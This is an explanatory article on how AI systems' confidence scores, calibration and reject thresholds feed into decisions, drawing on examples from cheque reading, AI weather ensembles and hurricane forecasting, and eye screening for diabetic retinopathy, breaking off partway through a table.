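# How AI systems' reported uncertainty feeds into decisions, and when it leads to refusal

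## From a reported probability to a decision

Many AI systems give each output a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. A program that reads handwriting may return the digit 7 with a score of 83%. A weather model gives a 30% chance of rain, and a chatbot will put a percentage on its own answer if a user asks for one. Someone still has to decide whether the handwriting program's reading at 83% should be accepted, checked by a clerk first, or withheld.

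There are four steps from measuring uncertainty to answering for the outcome, and a machine that reads bank cheques, one of the oldest examples, involves all four. First, the machine measures its uncertainty by computing how well the mark on the paper fits each possible digit. It then reports the result as a score. Next, a rule turns the score into an action, for instance posting the amount if the score is above 80% and otherwise sending the cheque to a clerk. Finally, someone answers for the outcome: if the bank debits £700 instead of £100, the customer complains to the bank, and the bank perhaps complains to the machine's maker. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. For example, a sensible rule can do harm because the score it uses is meaningless, or a rule may ignore an excellent score.

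### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty has two sources, and more training examples reduce only one of them. If the machine's training examples included few sevens with a bar through the stem, it will read barred sevens badly, and more examples will help. If a drop of water has washed out the stroke that separates a 7 from a 1, further training can't recover the stroke. The first kind of uncertainty is *epistemic* ("relating to knowledge") and the second is *aleatoric* ("relating to chance"), in the literal senses that Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) give in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) describes much the same usage across the field. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains when someone repeats the same experiment many times, while epistemic uncertainty usually concerns the model's parameters after training, which a larger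 training set would determine more precisely.

More data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty, so textbooks are wrong when they define it, as they often do, as whatever more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. There are two kinds of case, 0 and 1, and someone has tossed a hidden coin once, with result J. Every training example is of kind 0, and its label is a fresh coin toss that has nothing to do with J. The label of a case of kind 1 is J. Even after a million examples of kind 0, the uncertainty about the label of a kind 1 case stays at one full bit, yet seeing a single labelled case of kind 1 removes all of it. This uncertainty isn't chance in the world, since anyone who knew J would know the label. The definition therefore has to specify *which* data, because a million more cheques from one printer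 may carry no information about the digits of another.

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models or runs whose disagreement serves as the measure. Young shows that this disagreement can reflect the training procedure more than the state of the evidence. Under some conditions, all the members converge on one prediction, and the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. Under others, the disagreement is noise left over from the networks' random starting values. These are idealised extremes, and ensembles still rank answers rather well, though that is a different task from measuring uncertainty. But close agreement among the members is weak evidence that the models have had enough data.

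Bickford Smith and colleagues think the two words have to cover too many different quantities, and they start from the decision instead. Let $p$ stand for one's beliefs about an unknown $z$, and let $\ell(a,z)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. The uncertainty is then the expected loss that remains after choosing the best available action:

$$h[p]=\min_a \mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell(a,z)]$$

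This quantity is the variance when the loss is the squared error of a guess, and Shannon entropy when the loss is a logarithmic penalty on a probability forecast. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore face different amounts of uncertainty because their loss functions differ.

### Calibration and its measures

A score is *calibrated* when stated confidence matches actual frequency: of the outputs given 80%, about 80% are right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the condition as

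$$\Pr(Y=\hat y(X)\mid s(X)=t)=t \quad\text{for every } t\in[0,1]$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the truth and $s$ the score.

The usual way to look at calibration is a reliability diagram. An evaluator sorts past outputs into bins by their confidence and plots one point for each bin, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. A calibrated system puts its points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one puts them below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of outputs in it:

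$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the score reflects both calibration and *resolution*, which is the extent to which answers with different stated probabilities differ in how often they are right. The score can therefore improve without better calibration.

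### Ten questions and two models

When a system may withhold answers, two more numbers matter: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call the two quantities antagonistic. For example, a system that answers only its easiest case may have no selective risk, but it is useless because it leaves all the other cases unanswered.

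Good calibration does not guarantee a good trade-off between them. For example, two models might answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A reports 60% confidence in every answer, while Model B reports 95% in the six right answers and 85% in the four wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 60% | 85% |
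| Average confidence (accuracy is 60%) | 60% | 91% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Largest coverage with no errors | 0% | 60% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold, because any threshold either lets all ten through or stops all ten. Model B is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 90% removes all its errors and keeps all its right answers. Unlike A, B has *discrimination*, meaning that its scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the absolute values.

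Model A gets the better (lower) Brier score, even though model B is the better choice for someone who wants to abstain well. The Brier score equals squared calibration error minus resolution plus a constant for the difficulty of the questions, which is 0.24 for both models. Model A gets 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and model B gets 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.29. B has the highest possible resolution, but its overconfidence adds more to the score than its resolution subtracts. ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 80% to 100%, model B's ECE would be 0.31 instead of 0.37, and the diagram would show only one point, hiding the separation.

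Anyone with a record of past answers can fix B by replacing 95% with 100% and 85% with 0%, which makes B perfectly calibrated and keeps its answers in the same order. This doesn't work for A, because all ten of its answers have a score of 60% and would all get the same new score. Real scores can have a milder form of A's problem. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) is based on the observation that predictions with the same calibrated confidence may still differ in their risk of error.

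Any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the selective accuracy at each level of coverage, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes in passing. Rabanser and Papernot tested how much this matters on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in a hundred categories. They compared each network with an ideal that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. For a model with 60% accuracy, the ideal is 100% accuracy up to 60% coverage, then a decline to 75% at 80% coverage, which model B achieves. Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, consistently lowered the networks' ECE but left their distance from the ideal largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks closed more of the distance than any other method in the comparison, because averaging several networks reorders the answers.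 Histogram binning, a recalibration method that gives one value to a whole range of scores, can even make selection worse, because it creates ties and the system, like model A, cannot rank tied answers.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold cannot increase selective risk, the expected loss on the answers a system gives, as long as lower-confidence answers have at least as much expected loss as higher-confidence ones. This condition on the ranking is strictly weaker than calibration. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact requirement: no band of scores may be more accurate than the set of all cases above it.

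### Chow's rule

None of this determines where to set the threshold. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out how to set it in 1957 for machines that read numerals in magnetic ink, and returned to the subject at IBM in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's machines could *reject* a character, which meant sending it to be rescanned or inspected by a person.

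The derivation takes two lines. Let a right answer cost $C_c$, an error $C_e$ and a rejection $C_r$, and let $p$ be the probability that the machine's best guess is right. Answering has an expected cost of $pC_c+(1-p)C_e$, and the machine should answer when that is less than $C_r$, which means when

$$1-p<t=\frac{C_r-C_c}{C_e-C_c}$$

If a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 100 and a human review costs 20, then $t$ is 0.2 and the machine should act alone only above 80% confidence. At 85%, the expected cost of acting is 15, which is less than the cost of a review. At 75% it is 25, so a review is better. Weather forecasters call this comparison the cost-loss rule. A developer can explicitly tell a chatbot about such a penalty for errors.

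The 1970 paper also shows that the threshold describes the marginal case, not the average one. Chow derives $dE/dR=-t$, where $E$ is the error rate and $R$ is the rejection rate. At the 80% threshold, the machine would have got the last cases sent to review right four times out of five. Five such reviews cost 100 and prevent, on average, one error that costs 100, so reviewing cases above the threshold would cost more than it saves. Among the cases the machine keeps, the error rate is at most 20% and may be far lower. The paper also implies that a machine choosing between two options should never send a case to review if a review costs more than half as much as an error, since even a guess at even odds costs less on average.

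The figure of 20 has to include everything that follows from a rejection, the reviewer's mistakes among them. A reviewer who gets one case in twenty wrong brings the true cost to 25 and the threshold down to 75%. (A learned deferral rule, of the kind researchers have built for breast screening, estimates case by case whether the person or the machine is likelier to be right.)

Chow's rule takes the reported probability at face value, so it needs calibrated numbers. Model A's 60% is below the 80% threshold, so all ten questions go to review at a cost of 200. That is the best result A's scores allow, because answering all ten would cost 400. Model B's scores of 95% and 85% are both above the threshold, so the rule automates all ten answers. The four errors cost 400, although B's scores implied an expected cost of only 90. Using model A therefore costs half as much as using model B, even though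 only B's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising B's threshold to 90%, as a look at past results would suggest, reduces its cost to 80, with four reviews and no errors.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data, which include nearly every score in use. That seems a little too strict, because a score only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that when a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, which puts the threshold at 0.8, it makes no difference whether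 the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

The alternative is to tune the threshold on past cases. Franc and colleagues prove that three goals lead to the same form of strategy: the lowest total cost, the largest coverage within a given selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. In each case, the system accepts everything below some level of risk and rejects everything above it, so the score only has to rank cases well by risk. The last two goals are useful when the consequences of an error and a review are hard to compare, as when an error harms a patient and a review takes up a doctor's time.

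Doku's hospital data illustrate such tuning. The system assigned each of 10,000 encounters to one of twelve care pathways. Its score combined the margin between the two leading candidates with the share of relevant evidence in the record, so it is not a probability.

| Score | Encounters | Right pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% |
| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 64.8% |
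| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 86.1% |
| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 93.9% |

With the costs of 100 and 20 from above, the system should handle the bands in which it is right more than 80% of the time. These are the top two bands, so the threshold is 0.65. This automates 657 encounters and reduces the total cost from 200,000, for reviewing everything, to about 194,200. The saving is only 3% because the system is right on just 35% of encounters overall, not because its ranking is poor. Changing the threshold would not correct its wrong answers.

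Anyone who tunes a threshold on past data also assumes that future data will resemble it. Doku trained a film recommender on early ratings, tested it on later ones, and used the number of past ratings behind each prediction as the confidence score. Dropping the 10% of predictions with the fewest ratings behind them cut the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars. Dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none, because having many old ratings doesn't protect against a change in taste. Scoring confidence by disagreement within an ensemble worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that selective accuracy moved further from the ideal on corrupted pictures and on tissue images from a different hospital. Recalibrating on old data doesn't solve the problem, since shift typically damages calibration as well as ranking.

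### Four ways of not answering

People use "refusal" for several things that a system may do instead of answering. *Abstention* is withholding an answer because it is too likely to be wrong. *Deferral* is abstention in which a named person or second system then decides the case. If a cheque reader sets doubtful cheques aside and nobody reviews them, it has abstained but not deferred. A system can also *ask for input*, such as a cleaner scan or a word from the customer, and then answer after all. Asking is sensible when the missing information exists somewhere, as the hidden coin J did in Young's example. Deferral sometimes fails because whoever takes over the case lacks that information too. For example, a clerk who looks at the same washed-out digit on the same scan may do no better than the machine.

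In a *policy refusal*, the system declines because the request is not allowed, regardless of its confidence in the answer. For example, a bank's chatbot may have access to another customer's exact balance but refuse to disclose it, and changing a confidence threshold would not and should not change that. To the user, a policy refusal can look identical to an abstention caused by low confidence.

### Who decides

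The system or a person can make the decision, or they can divide it between them. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) gave survey respondents a four-level scale: full automation, the AI leading with human help, the human leading with AI help, and no AI at all. If we leave out the last level and consider only who makes the final choice, there are three arrangements.

In one arrangement, the system decides alone. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) defines a delegate as an agent that acts for a person without the person reviewing its choice, and notes that delegation is the only option when the person and the agent cannot communicate before each action. In a second arrangement, the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, as the cheque reader does. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, favours this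 partial automation when there are many decisions to make, because a person who receives advice on every case still has to make every decision. In the third arrangement, a person decides every case with the system's advice.

How a score is used affects which of its properties matters. Model B works well when a well-tuned threshold divides the caseload, because nobody reads the individual numbers. It becomes dangerous if a clerk sees them, because it would show 85% beside every one of its wrong answers. That would encourage overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

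Advice can also make decisions worse for reasons unrelated to the score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who counts some information twice, because they treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence when both have drawn on much of the same information. If the overlap is moderate, the pair still does better than the person alone, so the AI should decide alone only once it is better than the unaided person by some margin. If the overlap is severe, any advantage over the person is enough. These results come from a mathematical model with one particular human bias, so they show that adding a person can hurt, but not how often it does.

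*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates how much of a task the AI performs from how far it directs the activity. Its participants often described arrangements in which the AI did most of the work and a person kept control of the important decisions. Setting the probability threshold for automation is one such decision, made in advance for thousands of cases, and the threshold depends on whose costs are counted. If a wrong debit costs the bank 100 and a review costs it 20, the bank will automate above 80%. If the same error costs the customer 300, counting the customer's loss instead of the bank's would raise the threshold to 93%.

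## Weather forecasts made by AI ensembles

The bank in the last example set one threshold for all its customers, but weather services usually leave that choice to the people affected. They publish the probability of frost or a gale, and each farmer or harbour master decides how high it must be before protection is worth the money. The forecasting system itself never abstains, even for a day two weeks away, when today's measurements are little help and its forecast is vague.

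The probability comes from an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same period. Measurements of the atmosphere contain gaps and errors, and small differences in the starting conditions can grow into very different weather within days, so forecasters slightly change the starting conditions, the model, or both for each run. Each run is a *member* of the ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 of these members alongside one unchanged forecast. If 15 of the 50 predict gusts above 60 knots at a harbour, the probability is 30%. Leaving out the five lowest and five highest predicted gust speeds gives a range that should contain the actual gust speed about 80% of the time.

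### How AI models generate members

ECMWF's traditional ensemble solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI weather model instead learns how one state of the atmosphere follows from another by training on decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. An AI model that gives a single forecast can lower its average error by blurring it, because a smeared-out storm usually counts as a smaller error than a sharp storm in the wrong place. Developers add randomness to the model to produce an ensemble of sharp, different forecasts.

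*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that produces ensemble forecasts using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, the model starts from random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the two preceding weather states, until a plausible weather map remains. That map feeds into the next step, and thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Repeating the process with fresh noise produces another member of the ensemble.

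Its successor, WeatherNext 2, which Google announced in November 2025, needs only one pass through the network for each six-hour step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced the method, called a functional generative network. The program draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network, so each member comes from a slightly different version of the model. DeepMind also trained four networks separately. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that a 50-member ensemble takes 12 members from each network and one more from each of two networks. Roughly, the four networks represent uncertainty that the training data did not resolve, and the random numbers represent the variability of the weather.

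ECMWF has its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes the ensemble version, which also has randomness inside the model and can generate as many members as computing time allows. Like WeatherNext 2, it learns by minimising a score calculated from the whole ensemble.

### Scoring an ensemble

That score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For $N$ members $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and an observed value $y$, it is

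$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of an ensemble is its members' average distance from the truth minus half their average distance from one another. A lower score is better. For a single forecast, the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the size of the error.

Suppose tomorrow's wind is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60 knots. A narrow ensemble has members at 48, 50 and 52, and a wide one has them at 40, 50 and 60. If the wind turns out to be 60, the narrow ensemble's members miss by 12, 10 and 8, an average of 10. Its score is that average minus half the members' average distance from one another, or 10 − 0.89 = 9.11.

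| | Narrow: 48, 50, 52 | Wide: 40, 50, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS if the wind is 40 or 60 | 9.11 | 5.56 |
| CRPS if the wind is 50 | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| Average CRPS | 6.22 | 4.44 |
| Spread divided by skill | 0.2 | 1 |

The narrow ensemble scores better on the calm middle day but worse overall, and a single forecast of 50 knots scores worse still, at 6.67. On average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution, so training a network on the CRPS does not reward overconfidence. The formula slightly favours larger ensembles, so evaluators often use a "fair" version that divides by $2N(N-1)$ instead of $2N^2$. AIFS trains on a compromise between the two.

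The last row of the table shows the *spread-skill relation*. Spread is the root-mean-square distance of the members from their mean, and "skill", despite its name, is the root-mean-square error of that mean. In a well-calibrated ensemble the two are equal on average. Here the mean is 50 knots in both cases and its typical error is 8.2, but the narrow ensemble's spread is only 1.6. An ensemble with the same spread every day can still have a spread-to-error ratio of 1 and be as uninformative as model A with its uniform 60%.

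Ensembles become too narrow when the perturbations are too small, or when all the members share an error that the perturbations don't represent. Forecasters detect this with a rank histogram, which counts how often the observed value falls below all the members, between the lowest two, and so on. The histogram should ideally be flat, and a U shape means that the truth falls outside the ensemble too often. The simplest correction uses past errors to stretch the members away from their mean. For example, multiplying the narrow ensemble's deviations by five turns it into the wide one. If the mean is too low, forecasters have to shift the members as well.

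### Tests against physics-based ensembles

In December 2023, Price and colleagues reported that GenCast was more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. A year later, *AIFS-CRPS* reported that its model outperformed the same ensemble for most variables and forecast times up to about two weeks. For forecasts several weeks ahead, the model's advantage largely disappeared once the evaluators removed both models' average biases.

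Alet and colleagues used the weather of 2023 to test WeatherNext Cyclones, a sister model of WeatherNext 2 that DeepMind also trained on records of past storms. Its CRPS was better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.2% of targets, by 10.8% on average. Its forecasts were as good as those ECMWF made about 26 hours later for the same time. It also beat GenCast on 99.8% of targets, by 7.3% on average.

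These are DeepMind's own tests, but outside researchers have since confirmed many of the findings for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the insurer AXA and French research institutes, compared 49-member ensembles on storms from 2025. The team turned the members' forecast positions into a probability map and checked how much probability lay where the storm actually went. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so on 78%. WeatherNext 2's log score was better than ECMWF's by an average of 0.93, which means it typically put about two and a half times as much probability density at the storm's actual position.

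In the same test, both AI ensembles forecast peak winds that were too weak. Their rank histograms for wind were U-shaped up to intermediate forecast times, a sign of too little spread, while ECMWF's had a hump, a sign of too much. Part of the weakness comes from the grid, whose cells of about 28 km smooth out the strongest winds near a storm's centre. But the AI winds were also weaker than those in ECMWF's analysis on the same grid. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that both models are still influenced by the older reanalysis they first trained on, because its peak winds are too low. WeatherNext Cyclones reduces the problem by predicting a storm's maximum wind directly, as a separate output learned from storm records.

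By late 2026, the best AI ensembles were ahead of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on everyday weather and storm tracks, but not reliably on storm strength. But in a benchmark by Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Chalumeau and colleagues, an American physics-based ensemble gave better track probabilities than the AI ensembles in the comparison. Google's current flagship, WeatherNext 3, has 64 members and starts a new forecast every hour, according to Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather*. For rain, Google reports a CRPS up to 50% lower than that of physics-based models.

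### The cost-loss rule

The cost-loss rule is Chow's rule with protection in place of a review. A user should protect when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the event, $C$ is the cost of protection and $L$ is the loss it prevents. If securing the boats in a harbour costs 10,000 and prevents a loss of 50,000 in a gale, the threshold is 20%. At a probability of 30%, the harbour master should pay, because the expected loss is 15,000. The owner of a nearby campsite, who would pay the same 10,000 to prevent a loss of only 25,000, has a threshold of 40% and should do nothing. Both are right, and neither needs a different forecast.

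A single alarm for the harbour master and the campsite owner would serve one of them badly. Imagine 100 days with ten gales, and an alarm that sounds on 20 days, including eight of the gales. With no forecast, the harbour master would never pay for protection and would lose 500,000. With the alarm, protection costs 200,000 and the two missed gales cost 100,000, for a total of 300,000. A perfect forecast would reduce the total to 100,000, so the alarm achieves half of the possible saving. Forecasters call this share the *relative economic value*. The alarm has no value for the campsite owner, because acting on it costs 250,000, the same as ignoring the weather.

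When Alet and colleagues calculate this value for their ensembles, they try every probability threshold and keep the one that would have saved the most. The value therefore measures discrimination but not calibration. A user without a record of past forecasts has to take the percentages at face value. The narrow ensemble from the table gives a probability of zero for more than 55 knots, although the true probability is one in three. A harbour master who trusts it will lose about 16,700 on average instead of 10,000, and lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a forecast of zero can't exceed any threshold.

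### AI guidance at the National Hurricane Center

In hurricane forecasting, human forecasters come between the ensemble and the user. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast of each storm's position and maximum wind every six hours. For American coasts, it issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds and a warning about 36 hours before. A warning is either in force or not, so the forecasters in effect choose one threshold for everyone on that stretch of coast.

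NHC first used AI models in real-time operations in the 2025 season. That June, DeepMind began publishing live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones, with 50 ensemble members for each storm. Forecasters could see its tracks on the same screen as those of an AI ensemble from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. The WeatherNext tracks also reached forecasters sooner than those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which are typically 12 hours old when they arrive.

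Hurricane Melissa was the hardest test of that season. In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart describes the first forecasts, on 21 October, as very challenging because the models disagreed widely and the winds steering the storm were weak. Five days before landfall, when Melissa had winds of only 40 knots, NHC predicted that it would reach western Jamaica at 125 knots. The four-day track forecast was off by just 11 nautical miles. NHC gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and on 28 October Melissa struck Jamaica at 160 knots, killing 45 people there.

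DeepMind's ensemble mean was the best model for Melissa's track, and it was about as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better. On intensity, the official forecast had smaller errors than any model up to four days ahead. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the AI models identified the likely track and strength early. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) goes further and credits the model with enabling NHC's advance warning. The intensity results suggest that the forecasters' own judgment also improved the forecast.

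*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that, over the whole 2025 season, DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was better from 48 to 120 hours ahead. Hogsett's claim that the official forecast beats any individual model therefore didn't hold for tracks in 2025. For Atlantic intensity, the model and the official forecasts were comparable at most forecast times, and the National Hurricane Center predicted rapid strengthening better than the available models. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote DeepMind's paper, but they used the same verification procedure for its model as for every other model.

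The gap in track accuracy widened in 2026, when DeepMind increased the ensemble to 1,000 members. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September, the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. Its intensity forecasts were only about as good as NHC's. In October, conventional models at first showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly showed it heading towards the western Florida Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that NHC's blend of models nevertheless forecast the storm's strength better.

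Forecasters have a reason not to copy the most accurate track model, because its forecasts can swing from one run to the next, as they did early on for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026. A county can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. Lowry writes that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Average track error doesn't include the harm from such reversals, so it isn't enough to judge whether NHC gives up too much accuracy.

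Nearly all of these comparisons score the mean of DeepMind's ensemble members, not the ensemble's probabilities. NHC does check its forecasters' own probabilities that a storm will form. Of 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, those for the next two days were generally well calibrated, but those for the next seven days were too low when forecasters gave a 10% to 30% chance.

### Rare extremes

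Under the cost-loss rule, small probabilities matter to whoever has the most to lose. A hospital that would lose a hundred times what protection costs should act when the chance of disaster is 1%. If a disaster has a 1% chance, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 independent ensemble members will contain it, whereas about ten of 1,000 members should. This is the main argument for DeepMind's larger ensemble, but more members can't correct an error they all share. If a model makes every violent storm too weak, adding members only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

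*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models' persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength. ECMWF is working on this problem in AIFS. Lowry reports that the paper's correction cut AIFS's intensity error on 2025 storms to a third of its previous size, but as of September it applied only to the single forecast and not to the ensemble.

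Checking whether small probabilities are accurate takes many cases. If a system gives an event a 1% chance on each of 100 independent occasions, there is a 37% chance that the event never happens if 1% is right, and still a 13% chance if the true figure is 2%. Even in 2025, when the Atlantic had its second-highest total of hurricanes in the strongest category on record, there were only three.

The evidence on extremes is mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2026), cited by Chalumeau and colleagues, found that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking weather, though much of the earlier evidence of this kind concerns AI models that give a single forecast. In the 2025 cyclone test, the AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF was larger around the storms than over the whole globe, the opposite of what one would expect if they were good only at ordinary weather. However, Chalumeau and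 colleagues selected storms that had reached hurricane strength, so their test can't measure how often the ensembles predict a hurricane that never forms. A user who acts on a 1% probability will respond to many of these false alarms.

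## Eye screening: referring doubtful images and refusing unreadable ones

An eye-screening programme has to tell each patient whether to see a specialist, whereas a weather service can publish a probability and leave the decision to others. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, often before patients notice anything wrong, so clinics regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A grader grades each photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative, the most severe stage). Under international guidelines, patients with grade 2 (moderate) or worse should see an ophthalmologist.

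A neural network can grade eye photographs, but some are hard to classify even when they are sharp, and others are too dark or blurred to read. Researchers have mostly studied how a network can refer the hard ones to a specialist. The first device that US regulators allowed to diagnose without a doctor withholds a result only when the photographs are of poor quality.

### From weights to probabilities

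A network's output depends on its *weights*, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. After training, an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, so it gives one probability of disease for each photograph. Many other combinations of weights would have fitted the training photographs about as well, but some would give the same patient a different probability.

A *Bayesian* neural network takes all these combinations into account. It starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each combination of weights $w$ is before training. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior distribution:

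$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

For a new photograph $x$, every combination of weights produces its own probability of disease. The prediction is their average, in which more plausible combinations count for more:

$$p(\text{disease}\mid x,D)=\int p(\text{disease}\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

A toy network with a single weight, $w$, counts the tiny red dots that are an early sign of retinopathy. It multiplies the count by $w$, subtracts 2, and converts the result $s$ into a probability of disease with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the training data leave three values of $w$ equally plausible, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then all three give a probability of 12% for a photograph without dots. For a photograph with four dots, they give 23%, 50% and 77%, which average 50%. The distribution over weights is the same in both cases, but the predictions differ only for the second photograph.

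With millions of weights, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so engineers approximate it. In *variational inference*, they choose a simple family of distributions and search it for the member $q$ that comes closest to the posterior. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right]$$

The first term rewards weights that explain the training labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior and penalises precision that the data do not support. The common *mean-field* version gives each weight its own independent bell curve. This doubles the number of values to train, since each weight needs a mean and a width, and it ignores how weights compensate for one another.

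*Monte Carlo dropout* is much easier to add. Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step to keep the network from memorising its examples. They normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on approximates a form of variational inference. Each pass of the same photograph through the network then uses different units and gives a different probability. The spread of these probabilities depends partly on the dropout rate, which the engineers choose. The method works on networks already trained with dropout, but *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* points out that prediction time grows with the number of passes. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* uses the method and finds it practical, but acknowledges a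 controversy over whether it measures uncertainty in the Bayesian sense.

Engineers build a *deep ensemble* by training several ordinary networks separately, each from different random starting values, much as DeepMind did with its four weather networks. The ensemble uses the differences between the networks' answers as a substitute for calculating a posterior for any one network. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one.

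### One patient, ten readings

Suppose a clinic runs a photograph through its network ten times with dropout on. The probabilities of moderate or worse retinopathy, in ascending order, are 4%, 10%, 18%, 26%, 37%, 45%, 55%, 66%, 78% and 91%. Their mean is 43% and their standard deviation is 28 percentage points. Leaving out the lowest and the highest gives a rough 80% *credible interval* of 10% to 78%. A credible interval is a range that contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the model and the data. Here that quantity is the probability the network would give if its weights were known exactly.

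If the threshold for disease is 50%, a program that uses only the mean predicted probability will send home a patient whose mean is below 50%, even if the interval around it extends above 50%. A program that also uses the interval will refer the photograph to a specialist. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example in which the network wrongly labelled an eye diseased, with a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 27 points.

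A second patient might have ten readings of exactly 43%. Entropy, which is one bit for an even chance and zero for certainty, shows how the two patients differ. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual readings, and the epistemic part is the rest.

| | Readings from 4% to 91% | All readings 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 43% | 43% |
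| 80% credible interval | 10–78% | 43–43% |
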